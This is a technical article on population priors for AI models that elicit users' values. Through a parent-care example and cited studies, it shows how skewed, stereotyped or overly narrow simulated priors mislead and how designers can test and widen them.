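| Mathematics | 29.1 | 76.2 | 74.3 | 80.1 |
| Social | 31.4 | 71.3 | 82.1 | 87.3 |
| Commonsense | 18.2 | 55.2 | 72.4 | 78.2 |

The prompted model had no data about other users, so its low scores don't show that prompting can't work. The model trained by reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same profiles. But its only feedback was a score at the end of each conversation, which didn't show which questions had been useful. On mathematics, it learned to ask everyone the same questions. On three of the four tasks, it did worse than assuming every user is average.

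CAPE changed its next question in response to different answers 39% to 62% of the time. CollabLLM, a model trained for general conversation, did so 28% to 44% of the time but scored only 20 to 26, so frequently changing questions isn't enough by itself to score well.

CAPE's task is easier with simulated users than it would be with people. The same kind of simulation produced both the profiles it learned from and the users it was tested on. Bose and colleagues also removed criteria that fewer than three users cared about, which excluded some of the most unusual preferences. Simulated users can also be too agreeable. When they elaborated on their answers, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to attribute invented earlier statements to them, and the simulated users went along with it.

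### What the population, the model and the questions each contribute

Most of the accuracy in these studies comes from knowing what people in general answer. On the World Values Survey, VISTA's value model was right 72.7% of the time when it assumed an average user, and using a person's roughly 130 answers added 6.2 points. In the test of CAPE, the population average scored 75.5 across the four tasks, and five answers raised this by about 5 points. A person's own answers helped more on contested items, where they added 12.3 points to the 58.7% that VISTA's value model reached by assuming an average user.

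The probability model's contribution is harder to isolate, because a Bayesian method often also has more data than its rival. The cleanest test in VISTA's paper compares its value model with PAL and LoRe, which also learn from other respondents but don't compute a posterior. With full histories, accuracy on the World Values Survey was 78.9% for VISTA's model, 78.0% for PAL and 75.9% for LoRe. On PrimeX, VISTA's model and PAL were practically equal. So a posterior adds little accuracy when there are plenty of answers. Xu and colleagues preferred it mainly because they needed it to choose questions and decide when to stop.

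The advantage over a prompted language model is more consistent. OPEN's Bayesian model beat GPT-4 with the same answers, and Arcanjo and colleagues' explicit prior was never significantly less accurate than in-context prediction. The guessing game in the BED-LLM paper also shows what happens without an explicit check on the model's beliefs. GPT-4o named the right celebrity in 86% of games with the full method, but in 52% when BED-LLM stopped rejecting guesses that contradicted earlier answers. (A celebrity either fits an answer or doesn't, so the check probably matters less for values.)

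In CAPE, choosing questions well matters less than modeling the connections between preferences. Bose and colleagues kept CAPE's model but replaced its chosen questions with random ones. After five questions, CAPE had closed 24% of the gap between the population average and the true profile with chosen questions, and 21% with random ones. It needed one more random question to catch up. When CAPE instead ignored the connections between preferences, it stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked. We can't tell how much of VISTA's lead over adaptive testing comes from its choice of questions, because the two systems also use different models.

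A designer should therefore first collect answers from likely users and fit a model that learns which values go together, and only then work on question choice. Choosing questions well may save only one question, but that is a fifth of the total for someone who will answer five.

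## Why population priors fail where people disagree

A population prior lets an assistant guess a new user's values from what other people have said. The guess is fairly reliable when people hold similar values, as they do in the Chinese data on caring for an ill parent, but much less reliable on contested values. When Xu and colleagues had VISTA's value model assume an average user, it was 14 points less accurate on contested items than on the World Values Survey as a whole.

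A correct prior is still useful on a contested value, because it allows for disagreement and is therefore easy to overturn. Priors that understate disagreement are so confident that changing them takes many answers, and a new user gives only a few. A confident prior is right about almost everyone when nearly everyone agrees, but when people are split, it is wrong about a large group, and asking them more questions corrects it only slowly.

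### Skewed samples

Suppose the designer of the parent-care assistant surveys users of a career-advice app and finds that only 5% put family duty first, while 40% of the people the assistant will serve do. The table shows the probability, under each prior, that a user belongs to the duty camp after each successive "duty" answer.

| "Duty" answers in a row | Correct prior (40%) | Skewed prior (5%) |
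| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

After two "duty" answers, the assistant with the skewed prior still assigns a higher probability to the user putting choice first. After three, its probability that the user puts duty first is just below the 0.80 it needs to recommend that the daughter stay.

Many members of the duty camp will take longer than this, because one in five of their answers is "choice". If the assistant has to name a user's camp after three answers, it classifies only 51% of the duty camp correctly, compared with 90% under the correct prior. For the choice camp, accuracy rises from 90% to 99%. Overall accuracy is 80%, so a designer who looks only at the average might not notice that the assistant misclassifies about half of the duty camp.

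Surveying more users of the same app would only make the designer more confident in the wrong number. With 1,000 respondents, the 5% figure would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

A small sample can also miss a group entirely, even when the designer draws it at random from the right population. If a group makes up 5% of users, a sample of 20 includes no one from that group 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). It takes 59 respondents to bring that risk below 5%. A few dozen respondents were enough to beat a language model's prior on travel and cars, but they are too few to be sure of including every small group.

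If a prior assigns zero probability to a group, that probability stays at zero however many answers the group's members give. A list of simulated respondents assigns zero probability to anyone it leaves out, and the persona method of Wang and colleagues matches such a user to the closest personas on the list.

Suppose the list contains two kinds of persona, equally common, who answer "duty" 20% and 40% of the time. A user from the duty camp, which the list omits, gives five "duty" answers in a row. The system is then 97% sure that she is the second kind of persona, and it predicts a 39% chance that her next answer will be "duty", when the true figure is 80%. More "duty" answers will make the system surer of the match, but they can't raise its prediction above 40%.

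Simulated respondents may also underrepresent views that AI developers train their models not to express. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 language models predict groups' answers to questions from 20 datasets. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, even the best models often did worse than a guess that splits responses evenly among the possible answers. A model might well avoid the view that daughters should do more of the caring than sons, even though few people would call family duty itself an unacceptable value. If so, a designer who relies on simulated respondents would hardly see this view.

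### Averages that describe nobody

A population prior can also fail when a designer samples the right people but keeps only their average. Suppose members of the duty camp give family duty a weight of 0.9 and individual choice 0.1, and members of the choice camp do the reverse. The average duty weight is 0.42, which is far from the weight that anyone in either camp gives it.

The minimax regret example has three plans: the father moves in (utility equal to the duty weight), picks a care home (one minus the duty weight) or gets a live-in nurse (always 0.6). For a user with the average weight, the plans score 0.42, 0.58 and 0.60, so the assistant recommends the nurse. Every real user gets their second choice, worth 0.6, although their favourite plan is worth 0.9.

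The nurse is the best recommendation if the assistant can't ask anything, because the other two plans are each worth only 0.1 to a user they don't suit. But the average doesn't show how much the assistant could gain by asking. If every user had a weight of 0.42, no question could improve the advice. With two camps, one question raises the expected utility from 0.60 to 0.74, because the assistant can recommend moving in after a "duty" answer and the care home after a "choice" answer.

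Sorting people into types keeps the camps apart, but the designer must then decide what to do about people who fit no type. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) built simulated populations from the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory. They told a language model to imagine being a person who greatly values one of the ten, such as tradition, then combined its answers across all ten values. They cite research in which up to 53% of people had no single dominant value, and such people may fit none of the ten types.

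Yehudai and colleagues tried five ways of weighting the mixture. The table shows how closely the relationships between values in each simulated population matched those in human data, averaged over seven language models. A perfect match scores 100.

| Weights in the simulated population | Average match |
| --- | --- |
| All ten values equally | 79.4 |
| Human shares, leaving out people with no dominant value | 80.9 |
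| Human shares, with those people spread evenly over the ten values | 81.8 |
| Human shares, with an unprompted model in place of those people | 82.8 |
| More weight on values the model imitates well | 78.8 |

Realistic shares helped by only about three points. When Yehudai and colleagues looked at how values relate to behaviour, such as giving to charity, equal weights did slightly better than the fourth option on all seven models.

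Neither result shows whether a mixture like this would make a good prior. Both measures concern which values and behaviours go together, such as whether people who value tradition care less about excitement. They depend only indirectly on how many people hold each value, which a prior must represent accurately. The fourth option also uses one model's default outlook to represent more than half of the population. People with no dominant value can still disagree, and such a prior would probably miss much of that disagreement.

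### Too little spread

A prior with the right average can still be too narrow. Suppose the assistant places users on a scale where 0 is the population average, positive numbers favour duty and negative numbers favour choice. One user's true position is +2. She gives *n* answers that average exactly 2, and each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation *τ*, the assistant's estimate is

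2 × *n* / (*n* + 1/*τ*²).

The prior therefore counts as 1/*τ*² answers. That is one answer when the spread is 1, and 16 when it is 0.25.

| Answers | Estimate with spread 1 | Estimate with spread 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

With the narrow prior, the assistant needs 64 answers to reach the estimate that the wider prior gives after four. Until then, it is also overconfident. After four answers, its posterior has a standard deviation of 0.22, so the user's true position is about seven standard deviations from the estimate. An assistant that stops asking questions when its standard error is low would stop after these four answers.

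The narrow prior works better for a user at exactly 0. Her typical error after four answers is 0.1, compared with 0.4 under the wider prior. A designer who tests mainly on people near the average might therefore prefer the narrow prior, even though it fails for everyone else.

Language models seem prone to this error. Arcanjo and colleagues had to make their models' ranges about 16 times wider, and Hu and colleagues found that the problem depends on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models, trained only to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. They scored how well each model predicted the split of a group's answers, where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming an even split.

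On questions where people mostly agreed, the instruction-trained versions scored up to 40 points higher. Their advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and the base models scored higher once entropy passed about 80% of its maximum. For a question with two answers, that means a split more even than about 76/24. The 60/40 split in the running example is at 97%.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training rewards. A base model learns to give some probability to every answer that people write. Later training rewards replies that score well, so the model puts most of its probability on one good reply. They estimate that the instruction-trained models lost 1.7 points from this narrowing but gained 6.5 from following instructions better, so the extra training helped overall.

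Part of the difference between the models may arise because Hu and colleagues read probabilities directly from the base models but asked the others to state percentages. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41, and newer models may do better.

### Questions the assistant never asks

A skewed prior can also keep the assistant from asking the questions that would expose the error. The expected information gain of the question about the daughter's job falls from 0.268 bits under the correct prior to 0.056 bits under the 5% prior, because the assistant is already confident about which camp the user is in. An assistant that ranks questions by information gain would then rank many others above this one.

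If the assistant does ask, it may stop too early. Suppose it uses the rule from the earlier example and stops when the next question is expected to provide less than half as much information as the first. After one "choice" answer, the expected gain drops from 0.056 to 0.015 bits, so the assistant stops, 99% sure that the user puts choice first. It will misjudge the one in five members of the duty camp whose first answer is "choice".

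An assistant that asks questions only when the answers could change its recommendation might not ask any. It can ask at most three, and even three "duty" answers would raise the duty camp's probability only to 0.77, below the 0.80 threshold needed to change the advice. Looking further ahead solved this problem when the prior was correct, but it does not help here.

The designer could catch the error by counting answers. The skewed prior predicts that 23% of users will say "duty" when the assistant asks about the job, while 44% actually do. But if the assistant never asks, the designer has no answers to count. If the designer later refits the prior to the answers the assistant did collect, the 5% may go uncorrected for lack of evidence against it.

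### Stereotyping

Many designers adjust the prior to a user's age, religion or country, which helps if the adjustment is the right size. Suppose half of the assistant's users are religious, and 55% of religious users belong to the duty camp, compared with 25% of secular users, or 40% of users overall. A language model exaggerates the difference and estimates the shares at 75% and 5%.

The total is still exactly 40%, so a designer who compares only totals will find nothing wrong. But a secular user who puts family duty first now gets the same 5% prior as in the skewed sample. Two "duty" answers raise the probability that she belongs to the duty camp only to 0.46, when they should raise it to 0.84.

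Researchers can measure the exaggeration with *η*² (eta squared), the share of variation in answers that lies between groups. It is 0 if knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, and 1 if the group determines the answer. In this example, *η*² is 9% among real users and 51% in the model's version of them.

#### Evidence from two surveys

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found exaggeration on this scale. The study used 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. For each question, four language models, two versions of Claude and two of Llama, received the demographic details of about 100 real respondents. The models had to choose a single answer in one format and give a probability for every option in the other.

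In the US data, people's political views explain about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. A designer who trusted those answers would greatly overestimate how much conservatives and liberals disagree about banks.

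These are extreme cases. Apart from a few conditions where models often failed to give usable answers, the median excess in *η*² was between 3 and 14 percentage points. Part of that is probably due to chance, because Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full surveys but the models' figures from the small samples, which inflate *η*². With seven groups and 100 people, *η*² averages about 6% even if the groups don't differ. But chance can't explain a rise from 1.5% to 67%.

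The models also predicted individuals no better than simple statistics did. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that predicts each person will give the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the US survey, the table was right 59% of the time, and the best language model matched it. A logistic regression on the same demographics reached 62%. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 39% of the time, while the models were right 17% to 28% of the time.

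The lookup table had an advantage because Chen and colleagues built it from other people's answers to the same questions, and the language models didn't see those answers. A designer without such data can't build a table like this. Requiring an exact match is also a strict test when answers are on a ten-point scale. The best model's average error on the World Values Survey was 1.83 points, compared with 1.74 for the table, so the models were often close.

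The models predicted how the whole population divides much better, but only when they gave probabilities instead of single answers. So a prior can pass a check on population totals and still be wrong about particular groups and people, as in the example with religious and secular users.

A larger model didn't fix the stereotyping. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher median excess than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on both surveys. The predictions also depended on the order of the answer options, which should be irrelevant. Reversing the order changed about 10% of the two Claude models' predictions on the US survey, while repeating the prompt unchanged changed 1% to 3%.

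Models may have particular trouble predicting how answers vary with religiousness, which matters for questions about family duty. When Hu and colleagues asked models to predict a specific group's answers instead of the general population's, scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are and by 1.2 points for men and women. They chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

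#### A result that seems to point the other way

*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often ignore demographics. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 the profiles of 100 respondents to the World Values Survey and asked 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. With a plain prompt, the models picked the exact answer 28% to 41% of the time and the right side 52% to 73% of the time, depending on the model and topic. They call this slightly better than random but don't compare it with always predicting the most common answer, so even the 73% may reflect little knowledge of the person.

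On half of the questions, the models wrote opinions that took the same side whatever the person's background. For example, they always supported video surveillance in public places. A model also predicted that a man born in the 1970s would strongly disagree that university matters more for a boy than for a girl, but he had agreed.

Yu and colleagues tried to fix this by making the models consider more views. For every part of a profile, such as sex or education, the model wrote five opinions, summarised where they conflicted, and then answered. The answers became more varied but not reliably more accurate. GPT-4o-mini's exact accuracy on gender questions fell from 40% to 30%, and the spread of answers moved closer to the real one in only five of the nine combinations of model and topic. Asking for variety can therefore widen a prior without bringing it closer to how people actually answer.

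The same habit could explain why one study finds that demographics influence language models' answers too much and the other finds that they influence them too little. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model answers as the typical person with a given profile would. If 55% of religious users and 25% of secular users belong to the duty camp, such a model stereotypes completely, putting every religious user in the duty camp and every secular user in the choice camp. If each share moves by ten points, to 45% and 35%, the model puts everyone in the choice camp, regardless of religion.

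The topic of the questions probably matters too. Yu and colleagues blame the fixed views on training that rewards widely accepted moral positions, which would particularly affect questions about gender equality. The most extreme figures from Chen and colleagues are for US political views, and language models were presumably trained on a lot of text about what each side is supposed to think. In both cases, the simulated answers leave out much of the disagreement among people with similar backgrounds, so a prior built from those answers would be too narrow for users who differ from their group.

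### When a population prior does help

Defenders of population priors can reply that a prior improves estimates on average and that its influence fades as answers come in. Each claim is true under conditions we can state using the examples above.

Take the scale from choice to duty again, and compare an estimate that uses the prior with one that simply averages the user's answers. Let *d* be the user's distance from the prior's mean, *τ* the prior's spread, *σ* the standard deviation of the error in each answer and *n* the number of answers. The prior lowers the user's expected squared error exactly when

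*d*² < 2*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*.

Suppose the prior has a spread of 1, each answer has a typical error of 1, and each person gives four answers. The prior then helps everyone within 1.5 of the average. If positions really follow a Gaussian with a spread of 1, that is 87% of people, so even a correct prior makes the estimate worse for the other 13%. If the designer sets the spread to 0.25 when it is really 1, the prior helps only the 46% of people within 0.61 of the average.

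Replacing *d*² in the same formula with its average over the population shows whether the prior helps on average. When the real spread is 1, this average is 1. That is above the narrow prior's limit of 0.375, so the narrow prior hurts on average.

| Estimate after four answers | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Prior with the correct spread of 1 | 0.20 |
| The user's answers alone | 0.25 |
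| Prior with a spread of 0.25 | 0.65 |

A prior with the right mean helps on average, however many answers a person gives, as long as its spread is at least about 71% of the real spread in people's values. So the designer doesn't need to know exactly how much people disagree, but a prior with only a quarter of the real spread is worse than no prior. If the mean is also wrong, the prior needs a wider spread to compensate.

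How quickly answers correct a bad prior depends on how informative each answer is. The 5% prior makes the odds against the duty camp 12.7 times too high. A "duty" answer divides these odds by 4, and a "choice" answer multiplies them by 4. A member of the duty camp gives four "duty" answers for every "choice" answer, so correcting the prior takes about three extra answers on average. If answers match a person's camp only 65% of the time, it takes about 14.

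With the clearer questions, the defence is reasonable for an assistant that can ask ten of them. It would then correctly identify 88% of the duty camp under the skewed prior, compared with 97% under the correct one. The benefit is much smaller for an assistant that has to act after two or three answers, or whose questions are vague or repeat each other.

The prior's influence also can't fade if the prior assigns zero probability to the user's values, or if the assistant stops asking about them. Under the skewed prior, an assistant that stops after the first "choice" answer never collects the extra answers that would correct the prior.

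## Testing a prior and correcting it

A designer can catch a prior like the 5% one before launch by asking a few dozen likely users the same questions. The skewed prior predicts that 23% of users will say the daughter should turn down the job, while the true figure is 44%. A sample of 50 people would therefore give about 22 "duty" answers instead of the predicted 11 or 12, a gap that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the prior were right. The 50 people must come from the population the assistant will serve, not from the career-advice app.

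### Before deployment: a small human sample

Even a tiny sample can be more accurate than a simulated one. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six language models' answers to the World Values Survey with the human averages. A single respondent was closer to the average than the simulated data in 47.5% of cases, two respondents were closer in 60.8%, and 16 were clearly more reliable than the simulated data. But 16 people are too few to show with any certainty that the 5% prior is wrong, since the designer would expect seven "duty" answers instead of four.

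The designer should compare predictions with answers one question at a time, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total. The designer should also compare how much the predictions and answers vary. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) examined simulated answers from four public datasets. In three of them, the standard deviation of the simulated answers to a typical question was 49% to 63% of the human figure. In the fourth, a political survey, it was 99%.

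Checking only averages can favour the wrong model. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, had language models repeat an unpublished 2010 Korean experiment on buying instant noodles. No model predicted the distribution of quantities better than a baseline that used the pooled human distribution for every experimental condition. Some models that matched the human averages well were further from the human distribution than this baseline.

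On a question with two answers, the share of "duty" answers determines the spread, so the designer has to compare answers across pairs of questions. Suppose 44% of the answers to each question are "duty". If the population consists of two camps split 60/40, people give matching answers to two questions 68% of the time. If everyone has the same 44% chance of saying "duty", they match only 51% of the time. The error can also go the other way. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites findings that language models answer too consistently across questions. A prior built from such answers would make the assistant infer too much from each answer a person gives.

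If the prior depends on users' age, religion or country, the designer also needs to check it for each group. Chen and colleagues tested whether simulated answers can identify the group that holds a view most strongly. The models' answers exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold and identified the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases.

### Why overall accuracy hides the failure

Before a user has answered anything, the correct prior and the skewed 5% prior both predict "choice", and both are right 56% of the time. Accuracy doesn't distinguish them because it ignores how confident a prediction is. Log loss, which accounts for confidence, is 0.69 for the correct prior and 0.79 for the 5% prior. The 5% prior does worse than giving each answer a 50% probability.

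Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probabilities. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) uses a proper scoring rule to compare predictions of each person's answers with predictions based only on the frequencies of other respondents' answers. In the study by Chen and colleagues, all four language models had a higher log loss than the demographic lookup table on both surveys.

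Accuracy after a few answers is more informative, but only if the designer scores minority views separately. In the next table, the assistant has seen three answers and predicts a fourth. "Duty" answers are the minority view, at 44%.

| Method | All answers | "Choice" answers | "Duty" answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always predict "choice" | 56% | 100% | 0% |
| Skewed prior (5%) | 68% | 92% | 37% |
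| Correct prior (40%) | 74% | 78% | 68% |

Overall, the skewed prior beats the simple base rate by 12 points and is only six points behind the correct prior, but it misses almost two thirds of minority views, as the last column shows. That column isn't enough by itself, because a system that always predicted "duty" would score 100% on it, so the designer needs both columns and the total. Xu and colleagues report all three for VISTA's written opinions, where steering lowered accuracy on majority views by 2.1 points but still produced a net gain.

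Free-text answers have no most common option, so it is harder to tell which views are in the minority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) therefore asked people whether they considered their own opinion a minority one. Every model's summaries represented the opinions of people who said yes less well than everyone else's.

#### Comparing with the base rate

The base rate can predict people's answers better than a language model does. In *PrivacySIM* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted people's privacy choices from their profiles with 40.4% accuracy, while always predicting the most common answer reached 48.8%. That baseline had a small unfair advantage because its training data included the test users' own answers. Xu and colleagues avoid this by computing the base rate from other people only. On a question about abortion in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025),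 the most common answer was right 56% of the time after weighting, and GPT-4 was right 49%.

Ahn and colleagues explain why a system's predictions can look accurate even if they capture nothing about individuals. They split each answer into the average for that question and the person's deviation from it. Most people don't deviate far, so predicting the average for everyone gives a small error. This baseline beat the language model on all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The models' predictions accounted for only 2% to 11% of the variation in people's deviations.

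Some of what the models failed to predict was stable, not noise. In one dataset, people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, and 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to a person and a question. For example, someone might be traditional in general but think brothers should do as much of the caring as sisters. The language model recovered only about a tenth of this question-specific part.

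How much this matters depends on how the designer uses the simulated answers. A prior shared by all users doesn't have to predict individuals, but it needs the right distribution. If the prior changes with a user's profile, it should predict her answers better than the base rate does. Otherwise the profile adds nothing useful and can harm her through stereotyping.

### How many people a simulated sample is worth

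A designer can generate a million simulated answers in an afternoon, and a naive calculation would then give the resulting share almost no uncertainty. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, measure how much confidence such answers deserve. They start with questions that people have already answered and compute a confidence interval for each from the first *k* simulated answers,

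average ± *z* × *s* × √(*C*/*k*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the simulated answers, *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval and *C* is a factor above 1 that widens the interval. With a small *k*, the interval is wide and usually contains the human average. As *k* grows, the interval closes in on the model's own average and starts to miss the human one. Huang and colleagues pick the largest *k* at which misses are still rare and divide it by *C*. The result is roughly the number of real respondents the model is worth.

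On 385 opinion questions from US surveys, GPT-4o was worth about 58 human respondents, the most of the eight models tested. A random sample of 58 people would estimate an even split with a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points. On school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer. In *Synthetic social data*, by contrast, two respondents were usually enough to beat the simulated data. The models, questions and measures all differ, so a designer shouldn't assume these numbers apply to another system. The method also assumes that the new questions resemble those used to choose *k*, which may not be true if the earlier questions are about the economy and the new ones are about family duty.

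Huang and colleagues also relate the number to the size of the model's errors. If *μ* is the human share and *m* the simulated one, the error on a question is

Δ = (*μ* − *m*)² / (*m*(1 − *m*)),

and the model is worth about 3.84/Δ people, where Δ is the error that only one question in 20 exceeds. For the question about the daughter's job, the skewed prior gives Δ = 0.21²/(0.23 × 0.77) ≈ 0.25. If errors of this size mark the worst 5% of questions, the prior is worth about 15 people.

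A designer could therefore combine the prior with the 50 human answers by counting it as 15 more answers. The pooled share of "duty" answers is then 39%, which implies that 32% of users belong to the duty camp. If the designer instead counted 1,000 simulated answers as 1,000 people, the estimate would be 7%, and the human sample would hardly matter. The human answers alone would give the correct figure, 40%, but the designer can't know that in advance. More refined methods use the human sample to estimate the model's bias and subtract it, and *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes one from conjoint analysis.

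### During deployment: improbable answers

A posterior doesn't show whether the prior was any good. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the answers, so the posterior can strongly favor one persona even when that probability was tiny. In the earlier example of a persona list without a duty camp, the system gave its match a 97% probability after five "duty" answers, although the probability of those answers under the list was only 0.5%.

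Statisticians call this prior-data conflict. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) checks for it with a tail probability, the chance under the prior of getting data at least as improbable as the data observed. Under the 5% prior, three "duty" answers out of three have a tail probability of 3.3%, so an assistant that flags anything below 5% would flag this user. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) found that small changes in the prior can greatly change the conclusions when there is a conflict, but have little effect otherwise. The assistant should therefore not rely on the 0.77 it calculates for this user.

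One flag is weak evidence. Someone who clicks at random also gives three "duty" answers an eighth of the time, and even a correct prior will produce some flags, so the assistant should ask a flagged user another question before it changes anything. The number of flags across many users is much stronger evidence. If 100 users answer three questions each, the skewed prior predicts three such flags, but about 21 will occur.

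VISTA computes a related measure of how well a user's answers fit the pattern of values learned from other people. Xu and colleagues suggest asking more questions of users whose answers fit poorly, or steering less strongly for them, but they haven't tested either.

#### Questions the assistant must ask anyway

These checks fail if the assistant never asks the relevant questions. The designer should therefore reserve some questions for contested items, even if the answers are expected to reveal little under the prior. The designer should use the human sample rather than the prior to identify contested items, because a skewed prior makes a contested question look settled.

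For example, the assistant could pick one user in ten at random and ask each a single question about the daughter's job. After 1,000 users, it would have 100 answers, about 44 of them "duty" instead of the predicted 23. The assistant has to choose users at random, because choosing those it already suspects of favouring duty would give a misleading total.

A second rule protects individual users by requiring at least two answers on contested items before the assistant can stop. Under the skewed prior, the earlier stopping rule misclassified 20% of the duty camp after a single "choice" answer. With a minimum of two, only the 4% who give two "choice" answers in a row would be misclassified at the earliest stopping point. The drawback is that nearly everyone in the majority has to answer an extra question.

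### Mixing in a broad prior

If the designer suspects that the prior is too confident but doesn't know the right numbers, the simplest remedy is to mix it with a broad one. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for setting priors in clinical trials, gives a vague component 20% of the weight in an example, in order to limit the influence of any one prior. For the parent-care assistant, the mixture of the 95/5 prior with an even one gives the duty camp a starting probability of

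0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14.

| "Duty" answers in a row | Skewed prior | With 20% of an even prior | Correct prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

After three "duty" answers, the assistant can now recommend that the daughter stay, which it couldn't do before. The mixture also limits how much a bad prior can distort the result. Even if the original prior gave the duty camp zero probability, the mixture would start it at 0.10, and two "duty" answers would raise that to 0.64.

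This is worse for users who put choice first. The assistant used to be 95% sure of their view before asking anything, and now needs one "choice" answer to be that sure. Their careless answers are also more likely to mislead the assistant. The next table shows how often the assistant identifies each camp correctly.

| Answers | Duty camp, skewed prior | Duty camp, mixture | Choice camp, skewed prior | Choice camp, mixture |
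| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 64% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 51% | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| 4 | 41% | 82% | 99.8% | 97% |

The figures change unevenly because "duty" answers must outnumber "choice" answers by three under the skewed prior and by two under the mixture, and with three answers both rules require all three to be "duty". After four answers, the mixture raises overall accuracy from 76% to 91% if 40% of users actually belong to the duty camp. If the 5% estimate is correct, the mixture lowers accuracy from 96.9% to 96.5%. That small loss is worth accepting unless the designer is confident in a large, well-drawn sample.

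On a continuous scale, a mixture of priors adapts to the user. Suppose the mixture gives 80% of the weight to the narrow prior, with a spread of 0.25, and 20% to a broad prior with a spread of 1. After the earlier user at +2 gives four answers that average 2, the broad prior's weight rises to 94% because those answers are far more probable under it. The estimate is 1.5, compared with 0.4 under the narrow prior alone. For a user whose answers average 0, the broad prior's weight falls to 11%, so she keeps most of the benefit of the narrow prior.

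### Widening the whole prior

The designer can also widen the prior for everyone. When the right spread is uncertain, a prior that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow. In the earlier example with a true spread of 1 and four answers per person, the average squared error is 0.20 with the correct spread. It rises to 0.22 if the prior's spread is twice the true spread, and to 0.31 if it is half the true spread.

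Widening simulated answers takes more care. The usual method raises a language model's temperature *T*, which changes each answer's probability *p* to something proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). This flattens the distribution, but it also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, add a correction that keeps the average where it was. The new probability of answer *k*, with value *r*ₖ on the scale, is

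*q*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) × exp(*βr*ₖ),

and a simple search finds the *β* that restores the original average. Suppose a model predicts how people will rate a duty to care for parents, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Prediction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1% | 4% | 9% | 81% | 5% | 3.85 | 0.61 |
| Temperature 2 | 6% | 12% | 17% | 52% | 13% | 3.55 | 1.04 |
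| Temperature 2, corrected | 2% | 7% | 14% | 57% | 20% | 3.85 | 0.89 |

Abels and colleagues chose *T* for each question by fitting it to human answers on all the other questions. The corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones. But the correction leaves the average unchanged, even when it is wrong. It therefore does nothing for questions with two answers, where the average determines both shares, and could not have corrected the 5% prior.

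### Using real people's answers

Wang and colleagues reweighted a list of personas to fit real respondents. Reweighting can't add a group that is missing from the list, so it is worth combining with a broad component.

Fine-tuning a language model on human answers is riskier. In one comparison by Ahn and colleagues, it raised the typical spread of predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But it made both that model and a second one worse at predicting what was specific to each person and question. A prior can therefore pass the test on spread while predicting unusual answers for the wrong people. A simple regression trained on other participants' answers explained two to three times as much of the variation in people's deviations as the language model without fine-tuning, so it is the better first choice when such answers exist.

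#### Personas from measured values

Abels and colleagues also replaced the age and education in each persona with a real respondent's answers to ten World Values Survey items. These items place people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. A language model turns each answer into a sentence about the person. Another model uses these sentences to give a probability for each possible answer to a new question, and the average of these probabilities over many personas is the prediction for the country.

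They tested this with 12 language models on 35 other questions from the same survey in ten countries, including Sweden and Ghana. Value personas predicted national averages better than country labels or demographic personas for most combinations of model and country. The gains were largest for countries that are probably rare in training data, such as Ghana. Accuracy levelled off after relatively few personas, which limits the computing needed.

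Predictions were worse when the wording of the personas didn't guard against wider conclusions, such as that someone who opposes homosexuality must be conservative about everything. For the parent-care assistant, a persona might include the sentence "She feels bound to care for her father, but this doesn't make her religious."

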